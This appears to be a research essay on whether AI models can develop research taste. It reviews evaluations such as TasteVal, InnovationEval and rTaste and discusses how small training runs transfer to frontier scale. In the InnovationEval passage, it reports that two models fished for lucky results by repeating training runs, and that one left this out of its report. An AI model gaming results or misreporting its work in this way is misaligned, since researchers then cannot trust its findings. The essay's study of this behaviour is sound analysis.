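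More thinking between experiments seems to help. In one version of the test, Opus 5.0 could not sit idle until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It used the time to read more widely, make numerical predictions of results, and list conditions for stopping an experiment. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as at the ordinary maximum setting, and it cost 53% more. The interval for that ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so this increase could be due to chance, but the multiplier also rose from the low setting to medium and from medium to maximum.

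A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts, given each experiment's description and the earlier results from the same attempt. They divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that attempt. If scores had been changing by 0.02 on average and a prediction missed by 0.01, the scaled error would be 0.5.

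Using the last score as the forecast gives an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. The best models' error is about halfway between these figures, without the special training that outcome predictors get. The error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and on that trend models would close 90% of the gap in October 2030. The multiplier rose about 85-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 5.5, so better forecasting is probably not the main reason for the rise. Better proposals, or better use of the results, could matter more.

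### Rediscovering a technique that worked

InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI, has a much harder goal. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the TasteVal budget, to develop a new technique for the later stages of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper came out too recently for either model to have read it, and neither had internet access.

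By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the starting method. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even that by recalling existing methods. Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models then made their results look better than they were. Their transcripts show that they deliberately repeated nearly identical training runs to get a higher score by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its report, while Sol left them out of its report. Neglecting noise makes a researcher slightly less efficient on TasteVal, but here noise made a useless method look like a discovery. If such results went into an experiment log, a model trained on it would learn that the method works.

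GPT-6 Astra had apparently memorized details of SDPO and got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but stopped after several experiments went badly. Poor execution explains part of this, but so does poor judgment, because a researcher with good taste should be able to tell a bad idea from a good idea with a buggy implementation.

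The test is hard on the models in one respect, because Owen and Bye chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and many techniques fail for every one like it that works. They compared the models with a finished paper, not with people who had the same computing resources and didn't know the answer. Most researchers would probably fail such a test too. The test also covers only one technique, so the 15% could easily be quite different for another.

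### Choosing among one's own ideas

In *rTaste*, Kanke studied how models choose what to investigate, a decision that TasteVal leaves out. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, and each proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of copies. For each experiment, the agent set a threshold in advance and estimated the probability that the result would pass it. It also ranked the five experiments by how much they deserved to be done. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked ones, which makes the results an unusually good test of the rankings.

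Kanke scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often experiments from the other papers had passed. However, a fresh copy of the same model did about as well when given only the paper and the five short descriptions, so the agents' reading of the code and the literature made no measurable difference.

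The agents' rankings were less impressive. Three models judged the finished experiments and picked the agent's top-ranked one as the best 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well, trailing the top-ranked one by 3 percentage points (interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write the obvious experiment first and then rank it highly. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check, whether they worked alone or in teams.

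The judges rated 194 of the agents' 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new, and rated 73 of those as also going beyond the paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. So the agents could propose worthwhile experiments, but there is little evidence that they could pick out the ones worth running. All of these judgments came from models, and no people proposed or ranked experiments for comparison.

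One case also shows that a bare pass or fail can mislead. Four agents tested whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, and the reviewers read all four results as support for the idea. Three agents had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. In a log of only passes and failures, the same finding would appear as both.

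### What each test asks for

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests give models very different amounts of help.

| Test | What the model gets | What it has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | A problem, data and a score after each submission | Improve the score with little computing | Best model needs less than half the expert's computing |
| TasteVal with the scoring rule hidden | The same problem without scores | Also work out how to measure progress | Multiplier roughly halves |
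| InnovationEval | A problem and a strong method to beat | Find a technique as good as a published success | At most 15% of the gain |
| rTaste | A recent paper | Choose a question and rank experiments before seeing any results | First choice is the judges' favorite 38% of the time, against 20% by chance |

The level of performance to beat probably matters most. On TasteVal, a researcher can do well by combining known methods, and both the experts and the better models mostly did this. InnovationEval starts from a strong existing method that already captures much of what known techniques can offer, so further progress depends more on a new idea.

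Feedback also matters. A poor choice on TasteVal wastes a few hours at most, and the next score helps correct it, whereas the agents in rTaste had to commit to a ranking before seeing any results.

Some of the difference comes from the models, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are a few months older than Opus 5.5 and models currently improve a lot in that time. But Opus 5.5 was also in rTaste, where only 10 of its 65 experiments went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way, compared with 42 of 70 for GPT-6 Astra. So although Opus 5.5 chose experiments best within a fixed problem, it did not produce the most original questions.

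Studies of more open-ended work fit this pattern. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' own authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. According to the trade publication R&D World, they had trouble deciding which hypothesis deserved a week of computing and noticing when an approach had failed.

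The gap between designing a study and choosing a question also appears outside machine learning. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Newer models also fall short at the everyday work of a research organization. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

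### Does optimizing a metric count as taste?

One objection to TasteVal is that it doesn't measure taste, even if its numbers are right. The Researcher gets a problem, a number to improve and quick, accurate feedback. Google's tuning service Vizier also improves a number under those conditions, and nobody says it has taste. On this view, taste means judging which problem is worth solving and what would count as progress. Jaffe and Sherburn partly agree. They think progress on their tasks has come mostly from better tuning and moderately difficult adaptations of known methods, and that it may slow if further gains require new ideas.

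The objection goes too far, though, because the multiplier measures how much computing a researcher needs, not just whether the score improves. Trying one setting after another also raises a score, but slowly. A researcher who reaches the same score in half the time has picked better experiments or learned more from them, and people would call that taste in a human. The experts in the study did the same kind of work as the models and mostly succeeded or failed in the same way.

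When the scoring was hidden, the models lost about half of their multiplier, and the stronger model found better ways to measure its own progress. This is also hard to explain if the models were only following a number, since deciding how to measure progress is close to what they lack according to the objection. But these versions still came with a fixed problem, and the drop suggests that a good part of the models' success depends on a clean score.

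TasteVal therefore measures taste within a given problem, though under very good conditions for learning. Its feedback is fast and reliable, much like the feedback Kahneman and Klein thought reliable intuition requires. The results provide little evidence about how well models choose problems, where the other studies found them weaker.

Some forecasts depend on the distinction between choosing problems and choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. This raised the estimated chance that improvements in research taste alone make progress faster and faster, from 51% to 88%. The calculation assumes that results from one chip carry over to large training runs, and that the ability to choose problems improves as quickly as the ability to choose experiments. *rTaste* and the study by Hall and Myers make the second assumption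 look doubtful.

### Whether more outcomes made the difference

If AI can learn research taste from millions of outcomes, we would expect an AI system to beat the best of several experts at choosing experiments. But no published evidence shows that the models in TasteVal were trained on large logs of experiments. Their developers have such logs and could have used them without saying so. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training for this skill directly, and that taste may have improved as a by-product of general ability.

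The multiplier closely follows general ability. Since December 2025 it has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. This only weakly supports the by-product explanation, because almost anything that improves from one release to the next will rise with such an index. The same pattern would appear if a developer added more experiment records to each new model's training data.

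Other causes are also plausible. Newer models have better priors from pretraining, make better use of results that arrive during the attempt, and can think for longer. The version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking had a higher multiplier than the ordinary version, although the difference may have been luck. Both versions had the same weights, so additional outcomes seen in training cannot explain the difference. Reinforcement learning on programming and machine-learning tasks may also have contributed. That is a form of learning from outcomes, but the models' developers have not published how much of it involved choosing experiments.

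On TasteVal's tasks, the best people were not close to the limit of how well anyone can choose, since a model reached their scores with less than half the computing. That eases one worry about premise 3. But the test can't show that a learner gets past the human level by seeing more outcomes. If general ability was enough, the argument's conclusion is already partly true, for reasons unrelated to its premises.

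A direct test would train several copies of one model on different numbers of experiment records, plus one copy on the same amount of other text. If the copies with more records had higher multipliers on TasteVal, the records would be the likely cause. The effect would have to be large, or the test would need more tasks than the six on which Jaffe and Sherburn compared two versions of Opus 5.0. Their interval was too wide to distinguish an improvement of less than about 1.6 times from no improvement.

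## When small experiments mislead about large ones

TasteVal runs each experiment on a single chip, and most runs in any experiment log are small too. The most expensive decisions in AI research concern frontier-scale runs, which are about as large as the training runs behind the strongest current models. According to premise 4, AI can learn what the important decisions require from the outcomes available in bulk. That depends partly on whether a method that helps a small model also helps a large one.

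A *scale-dependent method* is a technique whose benefit changes with the amount of compute used in training. It may help more at a larger scale, help less, or help at one scale and hurt at another.

### A recipe that fails the small test

Suppose a lab is choosing between two training recipes. Let x be the computing in a run, as a multiple of the lab's usual small test. The removable error, which machine-learning papers call reducible loss, is

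1.00·x^(−0.050) for recipe A and

1.05·x^(−0.055) for recipe B.

In the small test, where x = 1, B's error is 5% higher than A's, but it falls slightly faster as compute increases. The ratio of B's error to A's is 1.05·x^(−0.005), which reaches 1 when x = 1.05^200, or about 17,000. Above that point, B is the better recipe.

| Computing, relative to the small test | A's error | B's error | B compared with A |
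|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 5.0% worse |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.815 | 2.6% worse |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.3% worse |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.491 | 2.0% better |

A millionfold gap between a small test and a frontier run is realistic. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts current frontier runs at about 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), and 10^20 is fairly ordinary for a small test. At the frontier scale, a lab using recipe A would need 1.5 times as much computing to match recipe B.

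A log of small runs would list B as a failure, and a model trained on the log would learn to avoid it. The lab would then have no reason to try B at a larger scale, so it would never see the outcome that could correct the mistake.

### The error that more small runs can't remove

When a researcher uses small runs to predict a method's benefit in a large one, the prediction can be wrong for two reasons. Luck changes the result of each small run, and the method's true benefit may differ between the two scales. Let σ be the standard deviation of the luck and τ the standard deviation of the mismatch between scales. Averaging n small runs divides the variance from luck by n but leaves the mismatch as it was. If the two are unrelated, the variance of the prediction error is

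τ² + σ²/n.

With σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, this is 1.25 after one run, 0.26 after a hundred and 0.25 after a million.

This is a serious problem for an argument that relies on large numbers of outcomes. A scientist who had tested a method 100 times at small scale could predict its large-scale benefit almost as well as an AI system that had tested it a million times, even if all the system's runs were independent.

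Testing more methods at small scale doesn't make small runs a better guide to large ones, because the gap between small and large results differs from method to method. If small runs overstate benefits by a similar amount for most methods, a learner can subtract that amount, but it can only estimate it by comparing small and large runs of the same methods.

### What the trend across scales adds

Researchers can often partly predict the mismatch from runs at several scales. In tests at 1, 10 and 100 times the small scale, recipe B is 5.0%, 3.8% and 2.6% worse than A. The gap shrinks by about 1.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computing. If the researcher extends that trend, they will expect B to overtake A after a little more than four tenfold increases from the small scale, far beyond the largest run they trained.

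Extending a trend also magnifies the effect of luck. Suppose luck changes the error of each run by about 1%. If the lab fits a line to the gaps at the three scales and extends it to x = 1,000,000, the uncertainty there is about 3.6 times what it is at any one scale. To be about 98% sure of picking the right recipe, the lab would need roughly 26 runs of each recipe at each scale. Together, these runs would use as much computing as 5,800 small tests, compared with two million for one full-size run of each recipe. More small runs help in this design because the trend has replaced much of the mismatch between small and large runs with noise, which averaging can reduce.

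This works only if the trend continues. The gap may start to close faster or slower beyond the largest test. The researcher also has to estimate how much of the error no amount of training can remove, and a wrong estimate changes the shape of the fitted curve. Runs at several scales therefore reduce τ to the error left in the fitted trend's prediction, which may still be large.

### Gains that small runs understate

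The transformer is a good historical example of a method whose benefit depends on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads text strictly in order. They trained both at sizes from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. Then they calculated how many times as much computing the LSTM needed to reach the same error, a ratio known as the transformer's compute-equivalent gain.

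The gain was 7.9 at an easy target and 29 at a harder one that took more computing to reach. Extending the curves gives an estimated gain of about 77 at the scale of large training runs in 2017, the year the transformer came out. A researcher with only small runs would have picked the right design but greatly underestimated how much it would help.

They also estimated where the efficiency gains up to 2023 came from. In their reconstruction, language models by then needed 3,360 times less computing for the same performance, or 11.7 doublings of efficiency. About 10.4 of those doublings came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the transformer, and a better division of computing between model size and training data. The other design changes they tested seemed to improve efficiency by about the same factor at every scale, and for most of them that factor was less than 2.

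Someone relying on small experiments would have judged most of these changes roughly correctly but badly underestimated the two most valuable ones. A learner could therefore have a good record on small-scale tests and still miss most of the progress.

These totals are uncertain because they come from extending trends in tiny models to runs of about 10^22 operations. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930 instead of 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might have narrowed the gap. On the other hand, they treated the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two studies that estimated this gain at 7 and 20 and found that it grows with the amount of computing used.

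Small experiments can also mislead about combinations of methods. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from individual changes, which multiply to a predicted 21.7-fold improvement in training efficiency, but the actual improvement from all the changes together was 7.9-fold. A model that learned from a log of single changes would probably overestimate the gain from combining them, unless the log also included tests of combinations.

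### How the first scaling laws went wrong

Research on how to divide computing between model size and training data shows the limits of extending trends. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted curves to many training runs of different sizes to learn how labs should use a larger computing budget. They concluded that labs should mostly train larger models and increase the amount of training text more slowly. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule named after their model, Chinchilla. Under this rule, a lab with ten times the computing should make both about 3.2 times as large.

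The 2020 team had followed the lesson of the crossing example by testing several scales and extending the trend. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later studies traced the error to features of the small runs. The team left embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, out of its parameter counts, although they make up a large share of a tiny model and little of a large one. It also kept the warmup, the initial period when the learning rate rises, the same length in every run. Both choices affected small models more than large ones, which changed the slope of the fitted curves.

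The two rules are about equally efficient within the range that the 2020 team tested, and the difference becomes large only beyond it. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that following the old rule at 2023 scales would have required 3.7 times as much computing. A million more runs with the same flaw would have produced the same wrong rule and more confidence in it. Researchers corrected the rule by changing how they ran and analyzed the experiments.

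### Choosing training text from small runs

Small experiments do better at choosing training text, and that choice may matter more than the model's design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model recipes and datasets published from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 operations, the newer datasets made training 12.0 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. These runs were small, so they may understate the benefit of any recipe changes that help more at larger scales.

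The most thorough test of transfer between scales is *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025). It covers 25 ways of preparing training text, such as removing computer code or keeping only the 10% of web pages that a filter rates highest. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each resulting dataset, using three random seeds for each size. Training all 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips.

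In about 80% of pairs of datasets, the one that was better for models with 150 million parameters was also better for the largest models. The largest models used roughly 45 times as much computing, so this is good evidence that small runs can guide choices about data over a moderate jump in scale. Some of the disagreements in the other 20% are due to luck, because the largest models' scores varied by up to 2 percentage points between random seeds.

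How well small models predicted the results of large ones depended heavily on the test. Results on ARC Easy, a set of science questions, could be predicted from models that used a hundred-thousandth of the computing, while results on a set of yes-or-no questions could hardly be predicted at all. On two coding tests, small models solved too few problems to show which dataset was better. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability the models gave to correct answers, the small models' results identified the better dataset 80% of the time. Here too, a log would be much more useful if it recorded more detail than a final score.

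Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting trends across model sizes, and surprisingly, none picked datasets better than a single small size with the same computing. The datasets' trends often crossed, so there were changes in ranking to predict, but these were hard to distinguish from noise, and extending a trend magnifies noise. Over a jump of only 45 times in computing, that noise may add more error than the trend removes. Trends could matter much more at frontier scale, over 100,000 times the computing of their largest models, but nobody has published a similar test that goes that far.

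Researchers can also make small runs more informative without making them bigger. Wang, Wu and colleagues point out in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) that data teams usually compare datasets with identical training settings, while the team that trains the large model tunes the settings to the chosen dataset. In one comparison, a slightly higher learning rate changed which of two datasets was better for the same small model.

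To fix this, they trained the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. The ranking of 23 datasets by models with 125 million parameters then correlated above 0.95 with the ranking by tuned models with 1 billion. When each update to the model is very small, the result depends mainly on whether the text pushes the model in a useful direction, and much less on how well the training settings suit the text. A large log of ordinary runs can't provide this information, because getting it requires running the small experiments differently.

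### When strict filtering stops paying

For some choices about data, the better option at small scale is the worse one at large scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens of web text with five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the sample. They trained models of several sizes, repeating the text for as many passes as helped.

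The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little computing and the best results with the most computing. After enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on unfiltered text than on filtered text, but a model with 15 million showed no sign that it ever would for four of the five filters. Even documents with their words in random order eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, though they hurt the smallest one. A strict filter leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same pages repeatedly, while one given unfiltered text is still getting new pages.

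Real training runs are still far from this reversal. Mohri and colleagues tested samples of different sizes and predicted that a full collection of 240 trillion tokens would work better unfiltered starting at around 10^30 operations, or 10,000 times the compute of a current frontier run. Filtering is therefore still the right choice, though perhaps it should be less strict than small tests would suggest.

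The best strictness for filtering training text also changes fairly smoothly with the amount of computing used. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates that the share of text worth keeping grows as C^0.25 on one collection and C^0.14 on another, where C is the computing used. With ten times the computing, a lab should keep about 1.8 times as much of the first collection and 1.4 times as much of the second. A learner that had seen only small runs would filter large ones too strictly, but seeing the trend would let it correct for this. It would need to measure the trend separately for each collection, since the estimated shares to keep at 10^23 operations are 30% and 10%.

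### Making settings carry over

Researchers made small tests of the learning rate more reliable by changing the training method. Under the standard setup, the best learning rate changes with a model's width, roughly the number of values it uses to represent each token, so a lab has to search again at every size. *Maximal update parameterization*, or μP, adjusts the starting weights and divides the learning rate of the main layers by the width, so in a model 32 times as wide, those layers learn at 1/32 of the rate. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that this keeps each correction to the weights about the same size relative to them, so the best setting for a small model also suits a large one.

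μP reduces τ for this one decision to nearly zero, and a few small runs can replace a search at full scale. But the theory only guarantees that the best settings eventually stop changing as models get wider. According to *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), the theory doesn't predict how soon this happens, and the evidence that it happens early enough to be useful comes from experiments.

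*On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) notes that μP deals with model size but not directly with longer training on more data. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that μP works mainly early in training, unless researchers also adjust weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), a particle physics study, found that learning rates from a small network made training unstable at large sizes. It did not use μP for settings that prevent overfitting, because those generally don't carry over to larger networks.

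The reason μP works is also less clear than it seemed. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that the learning rate carries over well even when the theory's assumptions don't hold. With one change, the standard setup worked about as well as μP. So a rule can be reliable across the sizes people have tried without anyone knowing when it will stop working.

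Choosing an optimizer, the procedure that calculates the corrections, is harder. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimizers at four model sizes. The type that includes Muon trained models with 100 million parameters 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard optimizer, but models with 1.2 billion only 1.1 times as fast. If the trend continued, Muon would have little or no advantage for frontier models.

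However, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon's advantage grows with batch size, the amount of text used to compute each update to the model. It reports a test on a 72-billion-parameter model in which Muon used batches twice as large as AdamW's. Large training runs tend to use large batches, so extrapolating from model size alone can lead to the wrong conclusion.

Later stages of training can again reverse which optimizer is better. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compared models after fine-tuning. Muon did better after pretraining on 2.4 billion tokens, but AdamW overtook it with more pretraining data. In larger models, this happened with less data per parameter. Fine-tuning made the Muon models forget more of what they had learned, which a comparison at the end of pretraining would not have shown.

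Reinforcement learning has similar crossings. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared two common methods, PPO and GRPO, in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO, unlike GRPO, trains an extra network to estimate how well an attempt is going. PPO was generally better with small batches, but GRPO caught up as batches grew, and it needed larger batches to catch up on more complex tasks. Someone who had located the crossing on easy tasks would therefore expect it at too small a batch size on hard ones.

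### Which decisions carry over

| Decision | What small runs show | What runs at several scales add |
|---|---|---|
| Which dataset to train on | The right choice in about 80% of pairs, over a 45-fold jump | Nothing measurable over that jump |
| How strictly to filter text | Too strict a filter | A fairly regular trend, different for each collection |
| Learning rate | The right value for wider models, with μP | A check on longer training and very large models |
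| Small changes to the design | Roughly the right gain | Confirmation that the gain is stable |
| A new kind of design | The right choice in the transformer's case, but far too small a gain | A sign that the gain is growing |
| Optimizer or reinforcement learning method | A choice that may reverse | A useful trend, if batch size and later training vary too |
| Model size against amount of data | The wrong rule in 2020 | The right rule in 2022, after better experiments |

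Small runs are most reliable as a guide to large ones when the jump in scale is short and the two differ only in size. They are least reliable when the large run meets a limit that the small one never reached, such as available memory or the supply of good text. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 change that reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value became clear only as models grew.

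Some methods can hardly be tested at small scale. Forethought points out that reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds at a task some of the time, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. On a model too weak to solve any of the problems, a good method and a useless one would both produce no improvement, so no number of such runs could show which was better.

A system that learned from millions of small runs could become very good at routine choices about data, settings and small design changes. These choices are a large part of a researcher's work, and many of the lessons from small runs would carry over to larger ones. The system would have much less advantage in recognizing a method whose main benefit appears only at scales it has never observed.

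### How much this slows software-driven progress

The same problem affects forecasts that AI systems could rapidly improve themselves through better algorithms, without more chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that scale-dependent methods weaken the case for such forecasts but expects the effect to be small.

Many of these forecasts depend on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next enough for progress to accelerate, and if it is below 1, progress slows. Researchers estimate r from past periods when computing was growing quickly. Some of the measured efficiency gain came from using scale-dependent methods at ever larger scales, and that part would disappear if computing stayed fixed.

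How much would disappear depends on how people measure progress. In Davidson's made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so efficiency seems to have improved 3.3-fold. A fairer test would be to train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 operations. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, the improvement was 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which is the right one for growth rates, the correction lowers r by about a quarter.

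The correction is smaller if the company measures progress more often. Davidson also imagines a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. If that factor grows steadily in between, a thousandfold increase in computing more than doubles it, a threefold increase raises it by 13%, and a 1.4-fold increase raises it by 4%. Comparing today's models with a design from many years ago would therefore exaggerate r a great deal, while comparing them with the company's own models from a few months earlier would barely exaggerate it. Davidson guesses that companies compare new models with their own recent ones.

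Forethought used a distant baseline and got a much larger correction. It calculated from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates that efficiency had doubled about every 7 months in practice, but would have doubled only every 13 months with computing fixed at 10^18 operations, which would cut the growth rate almost in half. The two results are compatible because they correct different measurements.

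Davidson's conclusion seems right if the guess about companies' methods is right. The companies haven't published the data that would confirm that guess, and Davidson asks them to. Even a modest correction could matter if r is close to 1. The correction in the first example would lower an estimate of 1.2 to about 0.9, which would change the forecast from accelerating to slowing progress.

We also can't infer much from this calculation about how well AI systems would choose what to test. Josephson argued that the largest advances need large experiments, and Davidson suggested in reply that researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones. Josephson thought this was possible partly because "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, enough to show many effects that depend on scale. If computing power stopped growing while the number of AI researchers multiplied,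 each researcher would have less of it. They could run fewer experiments of that size, or run many tiny ones and extrapolate much further.

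## How few outcomes exist at frontier scale

A lab that extrapolates from small training runs to a large one can confirm its prediction only by doing the large run, and few runs that large have taken place. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models that it believed had used at least 10^25 operations in training. Only two had estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI called one of those estimates speculative.

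| Developer | Models above 10^25 operations | Estimated above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | None |
| Google | 6 | None |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1 (speculative) |
| Meta | 2 | None |
| xAI | 2 | 1 |
| Seven others | 10 | None |

Eight of the OpenAI and Google models have no numerical estimate, so some of them could also be above 10^26. But the list overstates how many lessons there are about training a language model from scratch, because three of the models generate video, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 probably build on a model the company had already trained.

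The number has grown since then, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The lower figure now looks more plausible because Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The largest run with a public estimate, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26.

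Ritchie (2026) warns in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that these estimates can also be off by as much as a factor of 30. Half of the models in the chart Ritchie discusses have no estimate, and almost none of the past year's leading models have one.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published the prediction error of 13 base models (models before any post-training) it had trained since GPT-3.5. That is about three a year. OpenAI may have trained others, and some of the 13 may be well below frontier scale. Still, a dozen or so large runs is fewer than the 50 to 90 projects one scientist leads in a career.

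### What one run costs

The price of a run follows from the speed and rental price of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. It also estimates that Anthropic paid between $1.50 and $2.50 per H100-hour in 2024, with a median of $1.95. Chips never reach their peak speed in training, so suppose they manage a fifth of it, or about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes

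10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

which is 29 days on 100,000 chips. At $1.95 an hour, it costs about $135 million. This covers only the computing for the run itself.

The result fits the little that companies have said. Epoch AI estimates from test scores that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $49 million at these rates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

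The same money buys far more outcomes at smaller scales.

| Operations per run | Chip-hours | Cost per run | Runs for the price of one at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 69 million | $135 million | 1 |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $13.5 million | 10 |
| 10^23 | 69,000 | $135,000 | 1,000 |
| 10^20 | 69 | $135 | 1,000,000 |

The last row is close to the average run in the records of Wang and colleagues, which took about 65 H100-hours. So the million outcomes in the popular version of the argument cost about as much as one outcome at frontier scale. (Lin and colleagues paid several times more per run, because they rented newer chips at a much higher hourly price.)

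Suppose a lab has enough compute for two frontier-scale runs. It could train two large models, or use half the compute on 1,000 tests at a thousandth of the scale and train one large model with the best of what it finds. If those tests make training 1.5 times as efficient at full scale, they save the equivalent of half a frontier run on that model and on each later one. After two models, the savings equal the compute used on the tests. The second plan is usually better for making good models, but it produces one large outcome instead of two.

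### Where the computing goes

Labs seem to reason this way. OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between R&D and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, the latest year with an estimate, most of the R&D computing went to experiments and other research, and the rest to final training runs. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs.

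These shares imply that price isn't the main reason outcomes from large runs are rare. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Half of that would have paid for about 60 runs of 10^26 operations, but OpenAI published figures for only 13 base models from four years. It could have afforded more large runs, but only by giving up experiments.

The experiments are partly meant to make the final run less risky. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, led by Ted Moskovitz, as an effort to reduce uncertainty before the company uses the computing power. When such a team does its job better, a large run produces fewer surprises, so people learn less from it.

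Outcomes from full-size runs could become more common. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If computing power keeps growing at that rate and final runs stay around 10^26 operations, a lab could do four times as many of them each year as the year before. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which suggests that final runs could stay near that size.

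But if runs keep growing, the outcomes of past runs will keep becoming less relevant. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run from three years ago used 1/125 as much computing as today's largest, so its results have to be extrapolated, like those of any other small run. Experiments are getting bigger too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) found that the computing needed to develop the more demanding new pretraining methods doubles each year.

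### Why each large run teaches so little

A final run tests many choices at once. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations that went into just two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the simplest case, each innovation adds a fixed amount to a model's performance, so that

performance = baseline + effect 1 + effect 2 + … + effect 36.

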